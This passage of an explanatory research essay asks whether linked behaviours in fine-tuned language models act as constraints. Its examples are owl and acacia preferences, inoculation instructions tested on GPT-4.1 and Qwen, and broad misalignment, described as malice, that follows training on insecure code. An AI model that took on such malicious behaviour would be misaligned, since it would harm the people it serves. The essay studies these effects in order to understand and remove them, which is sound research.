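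The measurements are uncertain too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites a finding that the measured rate of misalignment can change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The usual measure also does not distinguish malice from a general loss of ability. The paper describes the reason for such broad generalization as still contested.

### When nothing rewards the second behavior

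Both biological accounts are meant to explain why a correlation persists when animals might do better without it. That question does not arise when a model is fine-tuned on owls, because the examples neither reward nor penalize a preference for acacias. The model can acquire that preference without learning any less about owls.

The preference for acacias is a correlated response that appears because nothing opposes it. This result shows that a link exists, but it can't show that the link prevents the model from reaching a better combination. The same is true of the broad misalignment that follows training on insecure code.

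To test for a constraint, researchers would have to reward the first behavior and penalize the second. They could train one of the linked models to prefer owls while training it to answer questions about trees as it did before. If it learned to prefer owls as quickly as a model that had seen no documents about Acaciawl, the link would not be a measurable constraint. If it learned much more slowly, the link would be the weaker kind of constraint, which delays a change without preventing it.

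Keeping a language model from learning one behavior may impair its learning of another. When Tan and colleagues used an instruction to keep GPT-4.1 from learning Spanish, the model also became worse at learning to use capitals. The same treatment did not have this effect on a smaller Qwen model, so the impairment may depend more on the model than on the behaviors. Repeating the experiment with insecure code and malice would be more informative, because those two behaviors have little in common on the surface and developers have a strong reason to want to eliminate one of them.
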